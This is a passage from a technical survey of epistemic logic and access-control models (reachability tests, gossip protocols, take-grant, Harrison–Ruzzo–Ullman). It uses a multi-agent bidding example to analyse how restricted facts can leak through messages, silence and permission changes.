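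This case also exposed an error in Pacuit and Parikh's 2005 paper. If $i$ reads $j$ directly, $i$ can learn anything that $j$ knows without any given third agent learning it. The paper also stated the converse, that if $i$ can learn what $j$ knows in this way, then $i$ must read $j$ directly. The 2007 chapter withdraws the converse because, with two parallel intermediaries, $i$ can learn through either one without the other learning the fact.

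Information that has to pass through a point must be available there, even if reporting is dishonest or incomplete. Kane and Naumov illustrate this with the telephone game. One person picks a four-letter word, and each of the next two people changes at most one letter. If the first word is "byte", the last cannot be "book", because the two differ in three letters. The middle word, such as "bite", must also rule out "book". The paper's Gateway axiom is the general rule that anything about the far end of a chain that follows from a message at the near end also follows from the message in between. *Knowledge in Communication Networks* (Naumov and Tao, 2016) extends the approach from chains to networks of any given shape, with a complete set of axioms.

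### What the test costs

To find $R(i)$, a program starts with agent $i$, adds the agents that $i$ reads, then the agents that those read, and stops when a round adds no new agents. The result is the closure of $\{i\}$ under reading. The program examines each link at most once, so in a system with a thousand agents and ten thousand links, it takes about ten thousand steps for each agent it tests. Combining the lists of starting facts takes time proportional to their length.

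Checking whether those facts settle $\varphi$ can be much harder. If the union contains every atom in $\varphi$, the program only has to fill in the values. But real systems also have background rules, such as "two firms with the same bank account have the same owner", which can settle a statement even when nobody in $R(i)$ starts with its atoms. The program then has to check whether the facts and rules together entail $\varphi$. With 30 atoms of unknown value, there are more than a billion combinations to check by brute force. Deciding entailment between statements of this kind is co-NP-complete, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. Modern solvers still handle many large cases quickly.

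The check is fast if every rule has the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one". Two such rules are enough for the bidders:

- If X owns bidder 1 and X owns bidder 2, then the bids have one owner.
- If Y owns bidder 1 and Y owns bidder 2, then the bids have one owner.

For each rule, a program keeps a count of the conditions not yet established. When it establishes a fact, it lowers the count for every rule with that condition, and when a count reaches zero, it adds that rule's conclusion to the facts. It stops when no rule adds anything new. The running time is proportional to the total length of the rules. This method does not handle rules with an "or" in the conclusion, such as "if the firm is foreign, X or Y owns it", which can force the program to consider each case separately.

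### When a message reveals more than its content

Suppose the authority wants to hide the owner of bidder 1 from the reporting agent. It installs a filter that lets the reporting agent read only one statement from the records agent: "X owns at least one of the two bidders." On its own, the statement rules out only YY. But the reporting agent knows that the records agent initially knew only who owns bidder 1 and reads no other agent. The records agent could be certain of the statement only if X owns bidder 1, so the reporting agent learns who owns bidder 1 despite the filter.

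Pacuit and Parikh give the general case. If $i$ reads "$p$ or $q$" from $j$, and $j$ cannot find out whether $q$ is true, then $i$ can conclude that $p$ is true. The 2005 paper calls what agents would learn without knowing the graph "surface knowledge". Here, that is only "$p$ or $q$".

Adding a link can make the same message less revealing. If the records agent could also read the payments agent, it might know the filtered statement is true from learning that X owns bidder 2, so the reporting agent could not rule out XX, XY or YX. Under full disclosure, the extra link would still give the records agent more to pass on, so it would not reduce what the reporting agent can learn.

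The reachability test already allows for this kind of inference, because it counts all of $j$'s starting facts as available to $i$. The inference is a danger when a designer gets a "yes" from the test and relies on a filter to prevent the leak. The designer then has to check both what each permitted message states and what it implies about its source, given the graph.

Restricting messages to single facts removes the problem. In Pacuit and Parikh's logic, if agents can read only atoms, an agent that knows "$p$ or $q$" always knows $p$ or knows $q$. Apt, Witzel and Zvesper (2009) prove a similar result in *Common Knowledge in Interaction Structures* for players who send messages to groups and announce only basic facts they held from the start. In this setting, whether players know the communication structure makes no difference to which negation-free statements they know.

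Knowing the communication graph does matter for conclusions about who has learned what. In one of Apt and colleagues' examples, a fact that only player $n$ knew at first reaches player $i$ through player $j$. If the only route from $n$ to $j$ runs through both $l$ and $k$, then $i$ can deduce that both of them learned it. If there are two routes, one through each, $i$ can deduce only that at least one of them did. If $i$ does not know the graph, it can deduce neither, since $n$ might have told $j$ directly. An authority that also restricts knowledge of who has seen the ownership data would therefore need to consider what agents know about the graph, even if every message contains a single fact.

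### From a leak back to a missing link

In July 2003 the columnist Robert Novak revealed that Valerie Plame was a covert CIA operative. Pacuit and Parikh use the case to apply the test in reverse. They treat the CIA as a part of the communication graph with no links to the rest, and assume that at first only its members know who its operatives are. Novak was outside the CIA, so no permitted communications could have told him about Plame. Since he did know, either a link or chain of links connected him to someone in the CIA, or the assumption about starting knowledge was wrong and he already knew. Pacuit and Parikh mention the second possibility in a footnote and set it aside because their subject is communication.

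A story about Parikh shows the same inference on a smaller scale. At a conference, someone asked him where one of his papers would appear, and he couldn't remember. Rao Kosaraju, a computer scientist standing nearby, named the journal. "You were the referee!" Parikh replied. Kosaraju's knowledge had revealed his link to the journal's editor.

We can infer that some part of the model is wrong, but not which part. Suppose that the scheduling agent in the five-agent system announces that both bids have one owner, and a review confirms that it knew this and wasn't guessing. According to the table, it could reach only the payments agent, so it should not have known who owned bidder 1. Any one of six unrecorded links would explain the leak, each letting either the scheduling or the payments agent read the records, audit or reporting agent. Alternatively, either agent could have known from the start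 who owned bidder 1, perhaps because a file in its context mentioned the owner.

Questioning the agents may not identify the route either. In an example from Pacuit and Parikh's 2005 paper, $i$ reads $j$, $j$ reads both $k$ and $m$, and $k$ and $m$ both read $r$, the original source. If $j$ reads the fact $p$ from $m$, then $j$ knows that $m$ knows $p$. But $i$ sees only $j$'s page, so it cannot rule out that $p$ came through $k$. An earlier version of the paper claimed that any statement that stays true once it is true could travel along a chain of links. "Agent $m$ knows $p$" is such a statement, and this example shows that it might not reach $i$. To reconstruct a leak's route, the authority would need logs of who read what, because the leaked fact looks the same whichever way it came.

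### What the test takes for granted

The logic rests on several premises, and they affect the two possible answers differently.

- *The graph and the distribution of starting facts are common knowledge.* The designer uses both to run the test, so an unrecorded link can make a "no" wrong. In one of Pacuit and Parikh's examples, Ann reads information from Bob while Charles secretly listens in, so Charles has a link to Bob that neither of them knows about. The paper describes cryptographic protocols as a way to prevent such links.
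- *Sources disclose everything they know.* Only a "yes" depends on this.
- *All agents share one language with a fixed set of atoms.* A clue outside that language, such as the shared director's name missing from the grid, can make a "no" wrong.
- *Sources do not notice when others read them.* In practice, a query can carry information in the opposite direction. If the reporting agent asks the payments agent, "Does X also own bidder 2?", the word "also" suggests that X owns bidder 1.
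- *Agents communicate only about facts of the world, which do not change, and what they start with is true.* Restricted facts about who knows what require the full logic, since the short test covers only statements built from atoms.

The links must also stay the same throughout the run, so a system where agents can grant one another access needs a different calculation.

### Agents that do not know the network

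Halpern and Petride (2007), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Global Function Computation*, drop the assumption that agents know the graph. Each agent starts with an input and some information about its own links, and they all try to compute a value that depends on the whole network. The agents follow a full-information protocol, in which each agent sends everything it knows to its neighbours in every round. Messages always arrive, and no agent fails.

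This can still fail in two ways. The information may not determine the value, however long the agents continue. Or an agent may have all the information it could ever get, and be able to determine the value from it, without knowing that it has enough.

The paper's example is a ring of three agents in which $i$ has input $a$ and reads $j$, $j$ has input $c$ and reads $k$, and $k$ has input $b$ and reads $i$. After one round, $i$ knows $j$'s input, and after two it also knows $k$'s. If all the agents know that the ring has three members, $i$ then knows the whole network. Otherwise, $i$ cannot rule out a ring of six in which the same three inputs appear twice in the same order. Each agent in the larger ring receives the same messages in every round as its counterpart in the smaller one, so the agents can never tell which ring they are in. If the inputs were bids, for example, they could not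 learn whether there were three or six.

Halpern and Petride prove that agents can compute a value exactly when, for every network they might be in, there is a round by which all the networks they still consider possible give the same value. They also show that agents can compute any value determined by the network within $d+1$ rounds if it is common knowledge that no two agents look the same locally, for instance because every agent has a unique name. Here $d$ is the network's diameter, the greatest number of steps between any two agents. For the ring of three, the bound is three rounds.

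The paper also gives a program that sends fewer messages by having agents forward only new information, and it still computes the value whenever any program could. Another version achieves the same result with even fewer messages, because agents send information only when they believe a neighbour would not otherwise learn it.

Hiding the graph from the agents therefore gives limited protection. It blocks the "$p$ or $q$" inference, because an agent that doesn't know what its source could have learned can't draw further conclusions from a vague statement. It can also protect facts about the network as a whole, such as the number of bids, as long as the agents have no unique names or other distinguishing features. But an agent that reads "X owns bidder 1" and "X owns bidder 2" can work out that the bids have one owner without knowing anything about the network.

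## How message order and exchanged contacts change what can be learned

The fixed-graph test lets every agent read every permitted source any number of times, so it finds what an agent could eventually learn. An actual run has a limited number of messages in a particular order. Message order cannot let an agent learn a restricted fact that the test says is out of its reach, but it can determine whether an agent that could learn the fact actually does. The graph may also change during the run if agents pass on one another's contact details.

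### A chain of messages in the right order

Chandy and Misra, in *How Processes Learn*, model a system as a set of processes with no shared clock and no limit on how long a message may take. Each process goes through a sequence of events, in each of which it sends a message, receives one or takes an internal step. A process cannot tell two runs apart if its own sequence of events is the same in both. Knowledge is defined as usual, with runs in place of worlds, so a process knows a fact if the fact is true in every run that the process cannot tell apart from the actual one.

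Suppose process $q$ does not know a fact at one time, and process $p$ later knows that $q$ knows it. Chandy and Misra prove that a chain of messages must have led from $q$ to $p$ between those two times. The chain may pass through other processes, but each must receive its message before it sends the next.

To see why, suppose there was no such chain. Then nothing $p$ did in the interval depended on what $q$ did. So another run is possible in which $p$ has all the same events but $q$ does nothing during the interval and still lacks the fact. Since $p$ cannot tell this run from the actual one, it cannot know that $q$ knows the fact.

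The bidders example shows how much the order of a chain matters. Suppose the actual world is XX, the payments agent reads the records agent once, and the reporting agent reads the payments agent once. The table lists the worlds that each reader cannot rule out afterwards.

| Order | Payments | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Payments reads records, then reporting reads payments | XX | XX |
| Reporting reads payments, then payments reads records | XX | XX, YX |
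| Both readings happen at once | XX | XX, YX |

The top row is the only case where the reporting agent learns that the bids have one owner, because no other case has a chain from the records agent through the payments agent to the reporting agent. The fixed-graph test gives "yes" for the reporting agent in all three cases because it allows the agent to read again later.

*Learning What Others Know* (Baltag and Smets, 2021) gives a rule for combining steps like these. A reading map $\alpha$ assigns to each agent $a$ the set $\alpha(a)$ of agents whose information it reads in one step, always including $a$ itself. A step with map $\alpha$ followed by a step with map $\beta$ is equivalent to a single step in which $a$ reads everyone in $\alpha(\beta(a))$, which contains the agents $a$ reads in the later step and everyone those agents read in the earlier one. The reporting agent therefore gets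 all three agents' information in the top row, but only its own and the payments agent's in the middle row.

The order of messages makes no difference if every agent hears everything. If one group shares all it knows with everybody and a second group then does the same, the result is as if both had shared at once. Permitted and stolen access also have the same effect on knowledge, provided that everyone knows who gained access to what. Baltag and Smets give the example of a hacker who publicly boasts of reading a database, which has the same effect as the owner openly granting the hacker access.

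A fixed set of agents has finitely many reading maps (64 for three agents), so a program can work out the effect of every possible sequence of readings by combining maps until no new ones appear.

### Learning from a message that does not arrive

Without clocks or limits on delay, an agent learns nothing from silence, because a message may still be on its way. Chandy and Misra use this to prove that no process can know that another has failed. A failed process sends nothing, so no chain of messages can start from the failure. Systems that detect failures with time-outs rely on assumptions about how fast processes run and how long messages take.

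*On Interactive Knowledge with Bounded Communication*, by Ben-Zvi and Moses, adds those assumptions. Its agents share a clock, and a message from $i$ to $j$ takes at most $b_{ij}$ units of time. Suppose Alice has agreed to send Bob a message at every tick of the clock until she learns a certain fact. If she learns it at time $t$ and stops, then by time $t+b$, where $b$ is the limit for messages from her to him, Bob will know that she has learned it because no message sent at time $t$ has arrived.

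An audit agent could reveal common ownership in the same way. Suppose it sends the reporting agent an hourly note that it has found no conflict between the bidders, and a filter blocks any message that mentions a shared owner. When the audit agent finds the match, it can no longer truthfully send the note, so it sends nothing. Once the latest possible delivery time has passed without a note, the reporting agent can infer the restricted fact, even though the filter checked every message and none mentioned a shared owner.

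In this setting, information can get from one agent and time to another in three ways: an agent remembers it, a message carries it, or a message fails to arrive by its deadline. Ben-Zvi and Moses prove that an agent can know that an unpredictable event happened elsewhere only if a chain of these steps leads from the event to the agent. The event must be unpredictable because agents can know about routine events without communication. In their example, Alice knows at 10 p.m. that Bob is in bed, because he always goes to sleep by 9:30.

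Silence conveys information only where a channel could have carried a message. A "no" from the fixed-graph test therefore still holds, as long as the graph includes every such channel. A designer might leave out a channel for routine status notes because their content seems harmless. Inferring something from silence also requires the sender to follow the arrangement and not crash. If the audit agent sometimes fails, a missing note may make common ownership more likely, but the reporting agent still cannot be certain of it.

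### Updating the model after a communication

Dynamic epistemic logic represents a communication as an operation that turns one model of the agents' knowledge into another. The simplest operation is a truthful public announcement, which removes every world where the announced statement is false. If someone announces to all three agents that X owns bidder 2, only the worlds XX and YX remain.

Private or unreliable messages need a richer operation, because agents may not know what has just happened. The standard tool is the action model, which Baltag, Moss and Solecki introduced in 1998. It lists the possible events, the condition under which each can occur, and which events each agent cannot tell apart. Castañeda, Rosenblueth and colleagues (2023) describe the update in *Comparing the Update Expressivity of Communication Patterns and Action Models*. Each world in the new model is a pair of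 an old world and an event that could occur there. An agent cannot distinguish two pairs if it can distinguish neither their old worlds nor their events.

Action models can become large because they have a separate event for each possible message. *Communication Pattern Models* (Velázquez, Castañeda and Rosenblueth, 2021) illustrates this with two generals planning an attack. One sends the other the time of the attack, either noon or dawn, and the message may get lost. The natural action model has three events, one for each time and one for the loss. With a thousand possible times, it would have 1,001.

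A communication pattern is a set of graphs, each showing one way the messages in a round might get through. It leaves out the content of the messages, and every sender passes on all it knows. For the generals, two graphs are enough, regardless of how many attack times they can choose from. *Communication Pattern Logic* (Castañeda, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete set of axioms for reasoning about these patterns.

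Let $g(i)$ be the set of agents that $i$ hears from in graph $g$, including $i$ itself. After the round, each possibility is a pair of a world and a graph, and the update rule is

$$(w,g)\sim_i'(v,h)\iff g(i)=h(i)\ \text{ and }\ w\sim_j v\ \text{ for every } j\in g(i)$$

An agent therefore notices whom it heard from and gains all that those agents knew, but it does not see who else heard what.

Suppose the payments agent sends everything it knows to the records agent, and the message may get lost. The pattern has two graphs, "arrived" and "lost", so the four worlds of the grid become eight possibilities. In the actual case, X owns both bidders and the message arrives.

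| Agent | Possibilities it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| Records | XX with the message arrived |
| Payments | XX or YX, with the message arrived or lost |
| Reporting | All eight |

The records agent now knows that the bids have one owner. The payments agent, which supplied the missing entry, does not know whether the bids have one owner or whether the records agent has found out. If the message had been lost, the records agent would still consider both XX and XY possible, but the payments agent would know the same things it knows now. A sender's own records therefore cannot show whether a breach took place, and an investigator would need to know what the recipient received.

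This model is needed only for facts about who knows what. For plain facts about the world, each agent gains the distributed knowledge of itself and the agents it heard from. The model can grow quickly. With two graphs per round, the bidders' four worlds become 4,096 possibilities after ten rounds.

Castañeda, Rosenblueth and colleagues prove that communication patterns and action models can each produce updates that the other cannot. In a communication pattern, a sender always passes on everything it knows, so these models suit agents that open their files to one another. Action models can describe an agent that sends one chosen sentence.

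### Sharing everything or only one topic

Designers may hope to prevent leaks by limiting what agents discuss. Galimullin and Velázquez-Quesada (2023), in *(Arbitrary) Partial Communication*, study communication in which a group $S$ tells everybody all it knows about a single topic $\chi$, such as "X owns bidder 2". A listener comes to distinguish two worlds only if some member of $S$ could already do so and the worlds differ on the topic. In symbols, agent $i$'s new relation is

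$$\sim_i'\;=\;\sim_i\cap\,(\sim_S\cup\sim_\chi)$$

Here $\sim_S$ is the group's relation, as in distributed knowledge, and $\sim_\chi$ links worlds where $\chi$ has the same truth value.

The table compares two topics with full sharing when the actual world is XX.

| What the agents share with everybody | Reporting | Records | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments shares what it knows about whether X owns bidder 2 | XX, YX | XX | XX, YX |
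| Records and payments share what they know about whether the bids have one owner | XX, YY | XX | XX |
| Records and payments share everything | XX | XX | XX |

In the top row, no agent mentions common ownership, but the records agent learns of it by combining the payments agent's entry with its own. In the middle row, the agents discuss only whether the bidders share an owner, and the reporting agent learns that they do but not which company it is. The records agent can also work out who owns bidder 2, although the agents never discussed that. Banning a topic therefore does not protect a fact from a listener that already knows part of the answer.

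How long checking takes depends on whether we know the topic in advance. If we do, a program can check the result in time polynomial in the size of the model and the formula. But the model itself may be enormous, because each extra independent atom doubles the number of worlds.

It is harder to find out whether *some* topic would achieve a goal. For example, the goal might be for the reporting agent to learn who owns bidder 2 without any agent learning that the bids have one owner. There are infinitely many possible topics, but each divides the worlds into those where it is true and those where it is false. The four worlds of the grid can be divided in eight ways, counting the division that puts them all on one side. With 30 worlds there can be more than 500 million. Galimullin and Velázquez-Quesada prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, so a program can solve it with a reasonable amount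 of memory but may need exponential time.

We can find the answer for the bidders by hand. In XX, the records agent knows who owns bidder 1, so if it learns who owns bidder 2, it also learns the restricted fact. Because these topics reach every listener, the records agent learns that X owns bidder 2 whenever the reporting agent does, so no topic achieves the goal.

### Gossip and the choice of calls

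In the gossip problem, each agent starts with one secret, and the aim is for every agent to learn all of them. Agents call each other in pairs, and after a call, both know every secret that either knew before it. In terms of links, a call is two full readings at once, one in each direction.

If every agent can call every other, $n$ agents need at least $2n-4$ calls for everyone to learn every secret when $n$ is four or more. Four agents can do this in four calls. In the table, each capital letter is the secret of the agent with the same small letter, and "ab" is a call between $a$ and $b$.

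| Call | $a$ holds | $b$ holds | $c$ holds | $d$ holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D |
| ab | AB | AB | C | D |
| cd | AB | AB | CD | CD |
| ac | ABCD | AB | ABCD | CD |
| bd | ABCD | ABCD | ABCD | ABCD |

Each further agent adds two calls, one to $a$ before the sequence in the table and one after it. If the same four calls are made in the order ab, ac, cd, bd, $a$ does not learn D. If a restricted fact followed from A and D together, $a$ could work it out after the calls in the table's order but not after the calls in the second order.

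These schedules need someone to plan every call. In *Knowledge and Gossip*, Attamah, van Ditmarsch and colleagues study agents that choose calls based on what they know. Under one of their rules, which later papers name Learn New Secrets, an agent may call another only if it lacks that agent's secret. If everyone can call everyone, this rule always succeeds, but it can take up to $n(n-1)/2$ calls. Six agents could need 15 calls, while a planner would need only eight.

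Agents outside a call may see who is calling whom, know only that some call is taking place, or be unaware of it. Attamah and colleagues show that this difference affects what agents know about one another, but not which secrets each agent holds. An authority that restricts only a plain fact can therefore ignore who notices the calls, provided that agents do not choose their next calls based on what they noticed. If it also forbids agents to learn who holds the fact, it must consider what they can notice.

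A gossip protocol succeeds only if every agent learns every secret. This is the opposite of keeping a fact restricted, which may fail as soon as one agent holds a particular pair of secrets. *Open Problems in a Logic of Gossips* (Apt and Wojtczak, 2019) mentions research on gossip with negative goals, where certain agents must not learn certain secrets. It also notes that, unlike in one-way reading, an agent can learn a new secret by calling only if it reveals its own.

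### When calls also pass on contacts

In dynamic gossip, callers also exchange telephone numbers, so the graph of who can call whom grows during the run. An agent's "number" could also be an address or an account name. *Dynamic Gossip* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, 2018) assumes that callers exchange all the secrets and numbers they have.

Suppose the reporting agent has the numbers of the records and payments agents, and neither of them has anyone else's. If links allowed only one-way reading, the reporting agent would be the only one that could learn whether the bids have one owner. With dynamic gossip, two calls are enough for the others to learn it without the reporting agent:

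1. The reporting agent calls the records agent. It learns who owns bidder 1, and the records agent gets the payments agent's number.
2. The records agent calls the payments agent. Both now know who owns both bidders.

The reporting agent made the second call possible but still doesn't know who owns bidder 2. On a fixed graph, the designer might have monitored the reporting agent because all the information had to pass through it. Once the reporting agent passes on another agent's number, information can bypass it.

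A graph is weakly connected if we can get from any agent to any other by following links, ignoring their direction. If the starting graph is not weakly connected, no sequence of calls can join its separate parts, because an agent can only pass on numbers from its own part. We can therefore combine the starting information of everyone in an agent's part and check whether it settles the restricted fact. If it doesn't, the agent cannot learn the fact.

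The rule for choosing calls affects whether all the agents in a connected graph learn everything. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues compare six rules.

| Rule | When agent $x$ may call agent $y$, if it has $y$'s number | Starting graphs on which everyone learns everything |
|---|---|---|
| Any Call | Always | Weakly connected, with fair scheduling |
| Token | $x$ has had no calls yet, or its last call was incoming | Weakly connected, with fair scheduling |
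| Spider | $x$ has had no calls yet, or its last call was outgoing | Weakly connected, with fair scheduling |
| Call Once | $x$ and $y$ have not spoken before | Weakly connected |
| Weak Call Once | $x$ has not called $y$ before | Weakly connected |
| Learn New Secrets | $x$ does not have $y$'s secret | Always on "suns", sometimes on other weakly connected graphs, never on "bushes" or "double bushes" |

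Under fair scheduling, any call that keeps being allowed eventually happens. Without it, two agents could call each other forever while a third waited. Learn New Secrets is the only one of the six protocols that can run out of allowed calls while some agents are still missing secrets.

The names in the last row describe the shape of the starting graph:

- In a *sun*, we set aside the agents that have no number but their own. From any remaining agent, we can reach any other remaining agent by following the numbers they have.
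- In a *bush*, every agent except one, the root, has exactly one other agent's number. Following these numbers always leads to the root, and at least two agents have the root's number.
- A *double bush* is two bushes that share one agent. That agent has the numbers of both roots, and nobody else has its number.

The smallest bush has three agents. Suppose the records and payments agents each have the reporting agent's number, but the reporting agent has neither of theirs. The reporting agent also has a secret of its own, such as a draft summary. The records agent calls the reporting agent first, and then the payments agent does. The payments and reporting agents now have every secret, but the records agent doesn't have the payments agent's secret. It can't call the payments agent because it doesn't have that number, and it may not call the reporting agent again because it already has that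 agent's secret. The protocol therefore gets stuck before every agent has every secret, but it still breaches the restriction because two of the three agents have learned that the bids have one owner.

On some graphs, success depends on which call comes first. *Strengthening Gossip Protocols Using Protocol-Dependent Knowledge* (van Ditmarsch, Gattinger and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which $a$ has $b$'s number, and $b$ and $c$ have each other's. If $a$ calls $b$ first, Learn New Secrets always succeeds. If the first call is between $b$ and $c$, $a$ can then get every secret from $b$, but $c$ never learns $a$'s secret. The agents can avoid this if $b$ and $c$ wait until someone calls them. Extra rules of this kind help on many graphs, but the paper uses a graph with six agents to prove that no set of extra rules makes Learn New Secrets succeed on every graph.

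### Which questions a program can settle

Computing whether the group can reach some knowledge ranges from easy to impossible, depending on what counts as knowledge and which communications we allow. Apt and Wojtczak collect results for gossip in which any agent can call any other and agents do not notice calls between others. The table lists these alongside the results for topics and for more general communications.

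| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does a given sequence of calls lead to a given distribution of secrets? | Decidable in polynomial time |
| Does any sequence of calls lead to it? | Decidable, NP-complete |
| After a given sequence, does an agent know a given statement about who holds which secrets? | Decidable, but probably not in polynomial time |
| The same question for knowledge about other agents' knowledge | Complexity open in 2019 |
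| Is there a topic whose discussion would achieve a given goal? | Decidable, PSPACE-complete |
| Can any sequence of general epistemic actions achieve a given goal? | Undecidable |

The second question is hard because the goal may require some agents to learn a secret and others not to learn it. If we ask only whether one agent could ever hold two secrets, extra calls can't hurt, so we can let everyone call everyone until nothing changes. But for a goal such as "the reporting agent learns who owns bidder 1 and the payments agent does not", a program may have to search through different orders of calls.

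The last question in the table is the general problem of epistemic planning. Given a model of what the agents know, a list of available action models and a goal, we ask whether some finite sequence of the actions achieves the goal, which may be about what agents know of one another's knowledge. Guillaume Aucher and Thomas Bolander proved in 2013 that no algorithm can answer this question correctly in every case, even with only two agents and actions that change nothing but knowledge. A program that tries longer and longer sequences will eventually find a plan if there is one. If there is none, the program may never stop, because each action can add new layers of uncertainty about who knows what, and the model can keep growing.

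Dynamic gossip about plain facts avoids this problem. Each of $n$ agents can gain at most $n-1$ secrets and $n-1$ numbers, so at most $2n(n-1)$ calls can give anyone anything new. For the three bidding agents, the limit is 12 calls. A program only has to track which secrets and numbers each agent holds, and there are finitely many combinations, so it can always determine whether a barred agent could come to hold the entries that reveal common ownership, even though the graph grows as the agents talk.

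## Permissions and shared stores that change who can read what

In dynamic gossip, the graph grows only when agents exchange contacts. In many computer systems, an agent can also borrow another agent's access, hand over its own, or create a new file that both can open. The take-grant model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder introduced in 1976, describes such changes with a few fixed rules. A program can quickly work out where these changes could lead, but no single program can work this out for every possible set of permission rules.

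### Gaining a right and obtaining the information

The model represents a system as a graph whose nodes are either subjects, such as users or agents, which can act, or objects, such as files, which cannot. A node can have up to four rights over another: read, write, take and grant. Four rules change these rights, and in each rule $x$ must be a subject.

| Rule | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
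| Take | $x$ has the take right over $y$, and $y$ has some right over $z$ | $x$ gets that right over $z$ |
| Grant | $x$ has the grant right over $y$ and some right over $z$ | $y$ gets that right over $z$ |
| Create | None | $x$ makes a new node, with any rights over it |
| Remove | $x$ has rights over $y$ | $x$ gives up some or all of them |

These rules determine who could gain the right to read a file, but a user without that right may still get the contents. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) gives an example in which Baker has no access to Charlie's file, but both can use a mailbox. Charlie copies the file into the mailbox, and Baker reads the copy. The paper calls gaining the right *de jure* acquisition, and getting the information, with or without the right, *de facto* acquisition. The two differ in practice because Baker's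 copy may be incomplete and will not show later changes to the file.

Four more rules describe de facto acquisition. In each, $x$ can obtain $z$'s information without gaining any right over $z$.

| Rule | Situation | Who must be able to act |
|---|---|---|
| Post | $x$ reads $y$, and $z$ writes to $y$ | $x$ and $z$ |
| Pass | $y$ reads $z$ and writes to $x$ | $y$ |
| Spy | $x$ reads $y$, and $y$ reads $z$ | $x$ and $y$ |
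| Find | $z$ writes to $y$, and $y$ writes to $x$ | $y$ and $z$ |

The mailbox is an example of the post rule. The rules also build on one another, because once $x$ can obtain $z$'s information, $x$ counts as reading $z$ in later steps.

### When information can reach an agent

If rights never change, the condition is close to the reachability test for a fixed graph. Information can get from $q$ to $p$ if $p$ has the right to read $q$, or if there is a path from $p$ to $q$ where, at each step, either the current node is a subject that can read the next node, or the next node is a subject that can write to the current one. Two objects in a row block the path because neither can move the information.

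If rights can change, the path may not exist yet. Bishop, in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, states the condition for this case. Information can get from $q$ to $p$ exactly when there is a sequence of subjects $u_1,\dots,u_m$ such that:

- $u_1$ is $p$ or can get the right to write to $p$ by following a chain of take rights.
- $u_m$ is $q$ or can get the right to read $q$ in the same way.
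- A "connection" or a "bridge" joins each subject to the next.

A connection from $u_i$ to $u_{i+1}$ means that $u_i$ can read $u_{i+1}$, that $u_{i+1}$ can write to $u_i$, or that $u_i$ can read something $u_{i+1}$ can write to. Either subject may first have to take the right it needs. A bridge is a path along which two subjects can pass rights to each other. The simplest bridge is a single take or grant right, in either direction.

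A bridge can let information pass between two subjects even if they have no file in common. Suppose $x$ has the take right over $y$. Then $y$ can create a file, $x$ can take the right to read it from $y$, and $y can write everything it knows there. Even a complete list of the files shared at the start may therefore omit some that the agents could use.

Bishop works through a small graph that fits the bidders. Suppose the reporting agent knows that X owns bidder 1 and must not learn that the bids have one owner. A bank file names the owner of bidder 2. The system also has a manager agent, a shared log and a file of access keys, with these rights:

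- The manager has the grant right over the reporting agent and can read the log.
- The payments agent can write to the log and has the take right over the key file.
- The key file holds the right to read the bank file.

With these rights fixed, nothing can reach the reporting agent, which reads none of these files and which nobody writes to. Nor can it ever gain the right to read the bank file, because no path of take and grant rights joins the manager to the payments agent. But the two sets of rules together produce a leak:

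1. The payments agent takes the right to read the bank file from the key file.
2. The manager grants the reporting agent the right to read the log.
3. By the post rule, the reporting agent can obtain the payments agent's information through the log.
4. By the spy rule, it can obtain the contents of the bank file, which the payments agent reads.

The reporting agent can now learn that X owns bidder 2 and that the bids have one owner. An audit of the agent's own rights would show no access to the bank file.

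A program can check Bishop's condition in time proportional to the size of the initial graph, even though agents may create any number of new nodes. The condition covers one source at a time, but a restricted fact may depend on several. Taking, granting and creating only add to the graph, so collecting one source never prevents the agents from collecting another. We can therefore find every source whose contents could reach an agent and check whether the fact follows from them together.

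The model assumes that every subject cooperates fully. Subjects can cooperate unintentionally, since the manager may have opened the log to the reporting agent for an ordinary task. Bishop and Snyder suggest counting how many subjects must cooperate, because a transfer that needs many of them is less likely. *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1996) works out the number of actors needed and uses it to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft of information.

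### Why no algorithm handles every permission system

Also in 1976, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied a much more general model in *Protection in Operating Systems*. Its table has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. The designer writes the commands that change the table. Each command can check whether certain cells contain certain rights and then add or delete rights, rows or columns. The "safety problem" is whether a given subject can ever acquire a given right.

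Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can solve the safety problem for every such system. *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005) outlines the proof. It makes a permission system simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Rights stand for the symbols on the machine's tape, commands carry out its instructions, and new subjects extend the tape. One right appears only if the machine halts. An algorithm for the safety problem could therefore determine whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

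This proof depends on commands being able to add rows and columns without limit. If they could not add any, there would be finitely many tables, and a program could in principle search them all. The number would still be large, since five subjects with four possible rights over one another and themselves already give $2^{100}$ tables.

Take-grant also allows unlimited creation, but a new node starts with only one link, from its creator. In Bishop and Snyder's proof, an original subject can replace all the nodes that descend from it. New nodes can help rights and information move, but they never connect parts of the graph that had no route between them, so a program needs to examine only the original graph. In the general model, by contrast, commands can use new entities as blank tape and make later steps depend on its contents.

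Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is also decidable when each command performs only one operation. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found and corrected an error in the proof of how hard that case is. The restriction is severe because it excludes any command that both creates a file and gives its creator the right to read it. It also excludes take-grant's create rule, which likewise performs two operations.

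A designer may still be able to analyze a particular system despite this result. But if agents can write scripts that test and alter permissions in arbitrary ways, the designer cannot rely on any general method to determine which permissions could result. Limiting changes to a small set of fixed rules like take-grant's avoids this problem.

### Drawing a shared store as a node

Merritt and Taubenfeld (1991), in *Knowledge in Shared Memory Systems*, study processes that communicate by reading and writing shared memory. They show that results about how processes gain and lose knowledge by passing messages also hold for shared memory. For instance, Chandy and Misra's chain theorem has a counterpart in which a write followed by a read replaces a message. If the reporting agent last read a store before the records agent wrote to it, the reporting agent cannot have learned anything from that write.

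Unlike a message, which has a recipient, an entry in a store is available to anyone who can read the store, including agents that gain access long after the writer has shut down. An agent can also overwrite an entry before anyone reads it, so a small store can limit what the agents learn. Merritt and Taubenfeld also analyse how much shared memory is needed for processes to learn certain kinds of facts.

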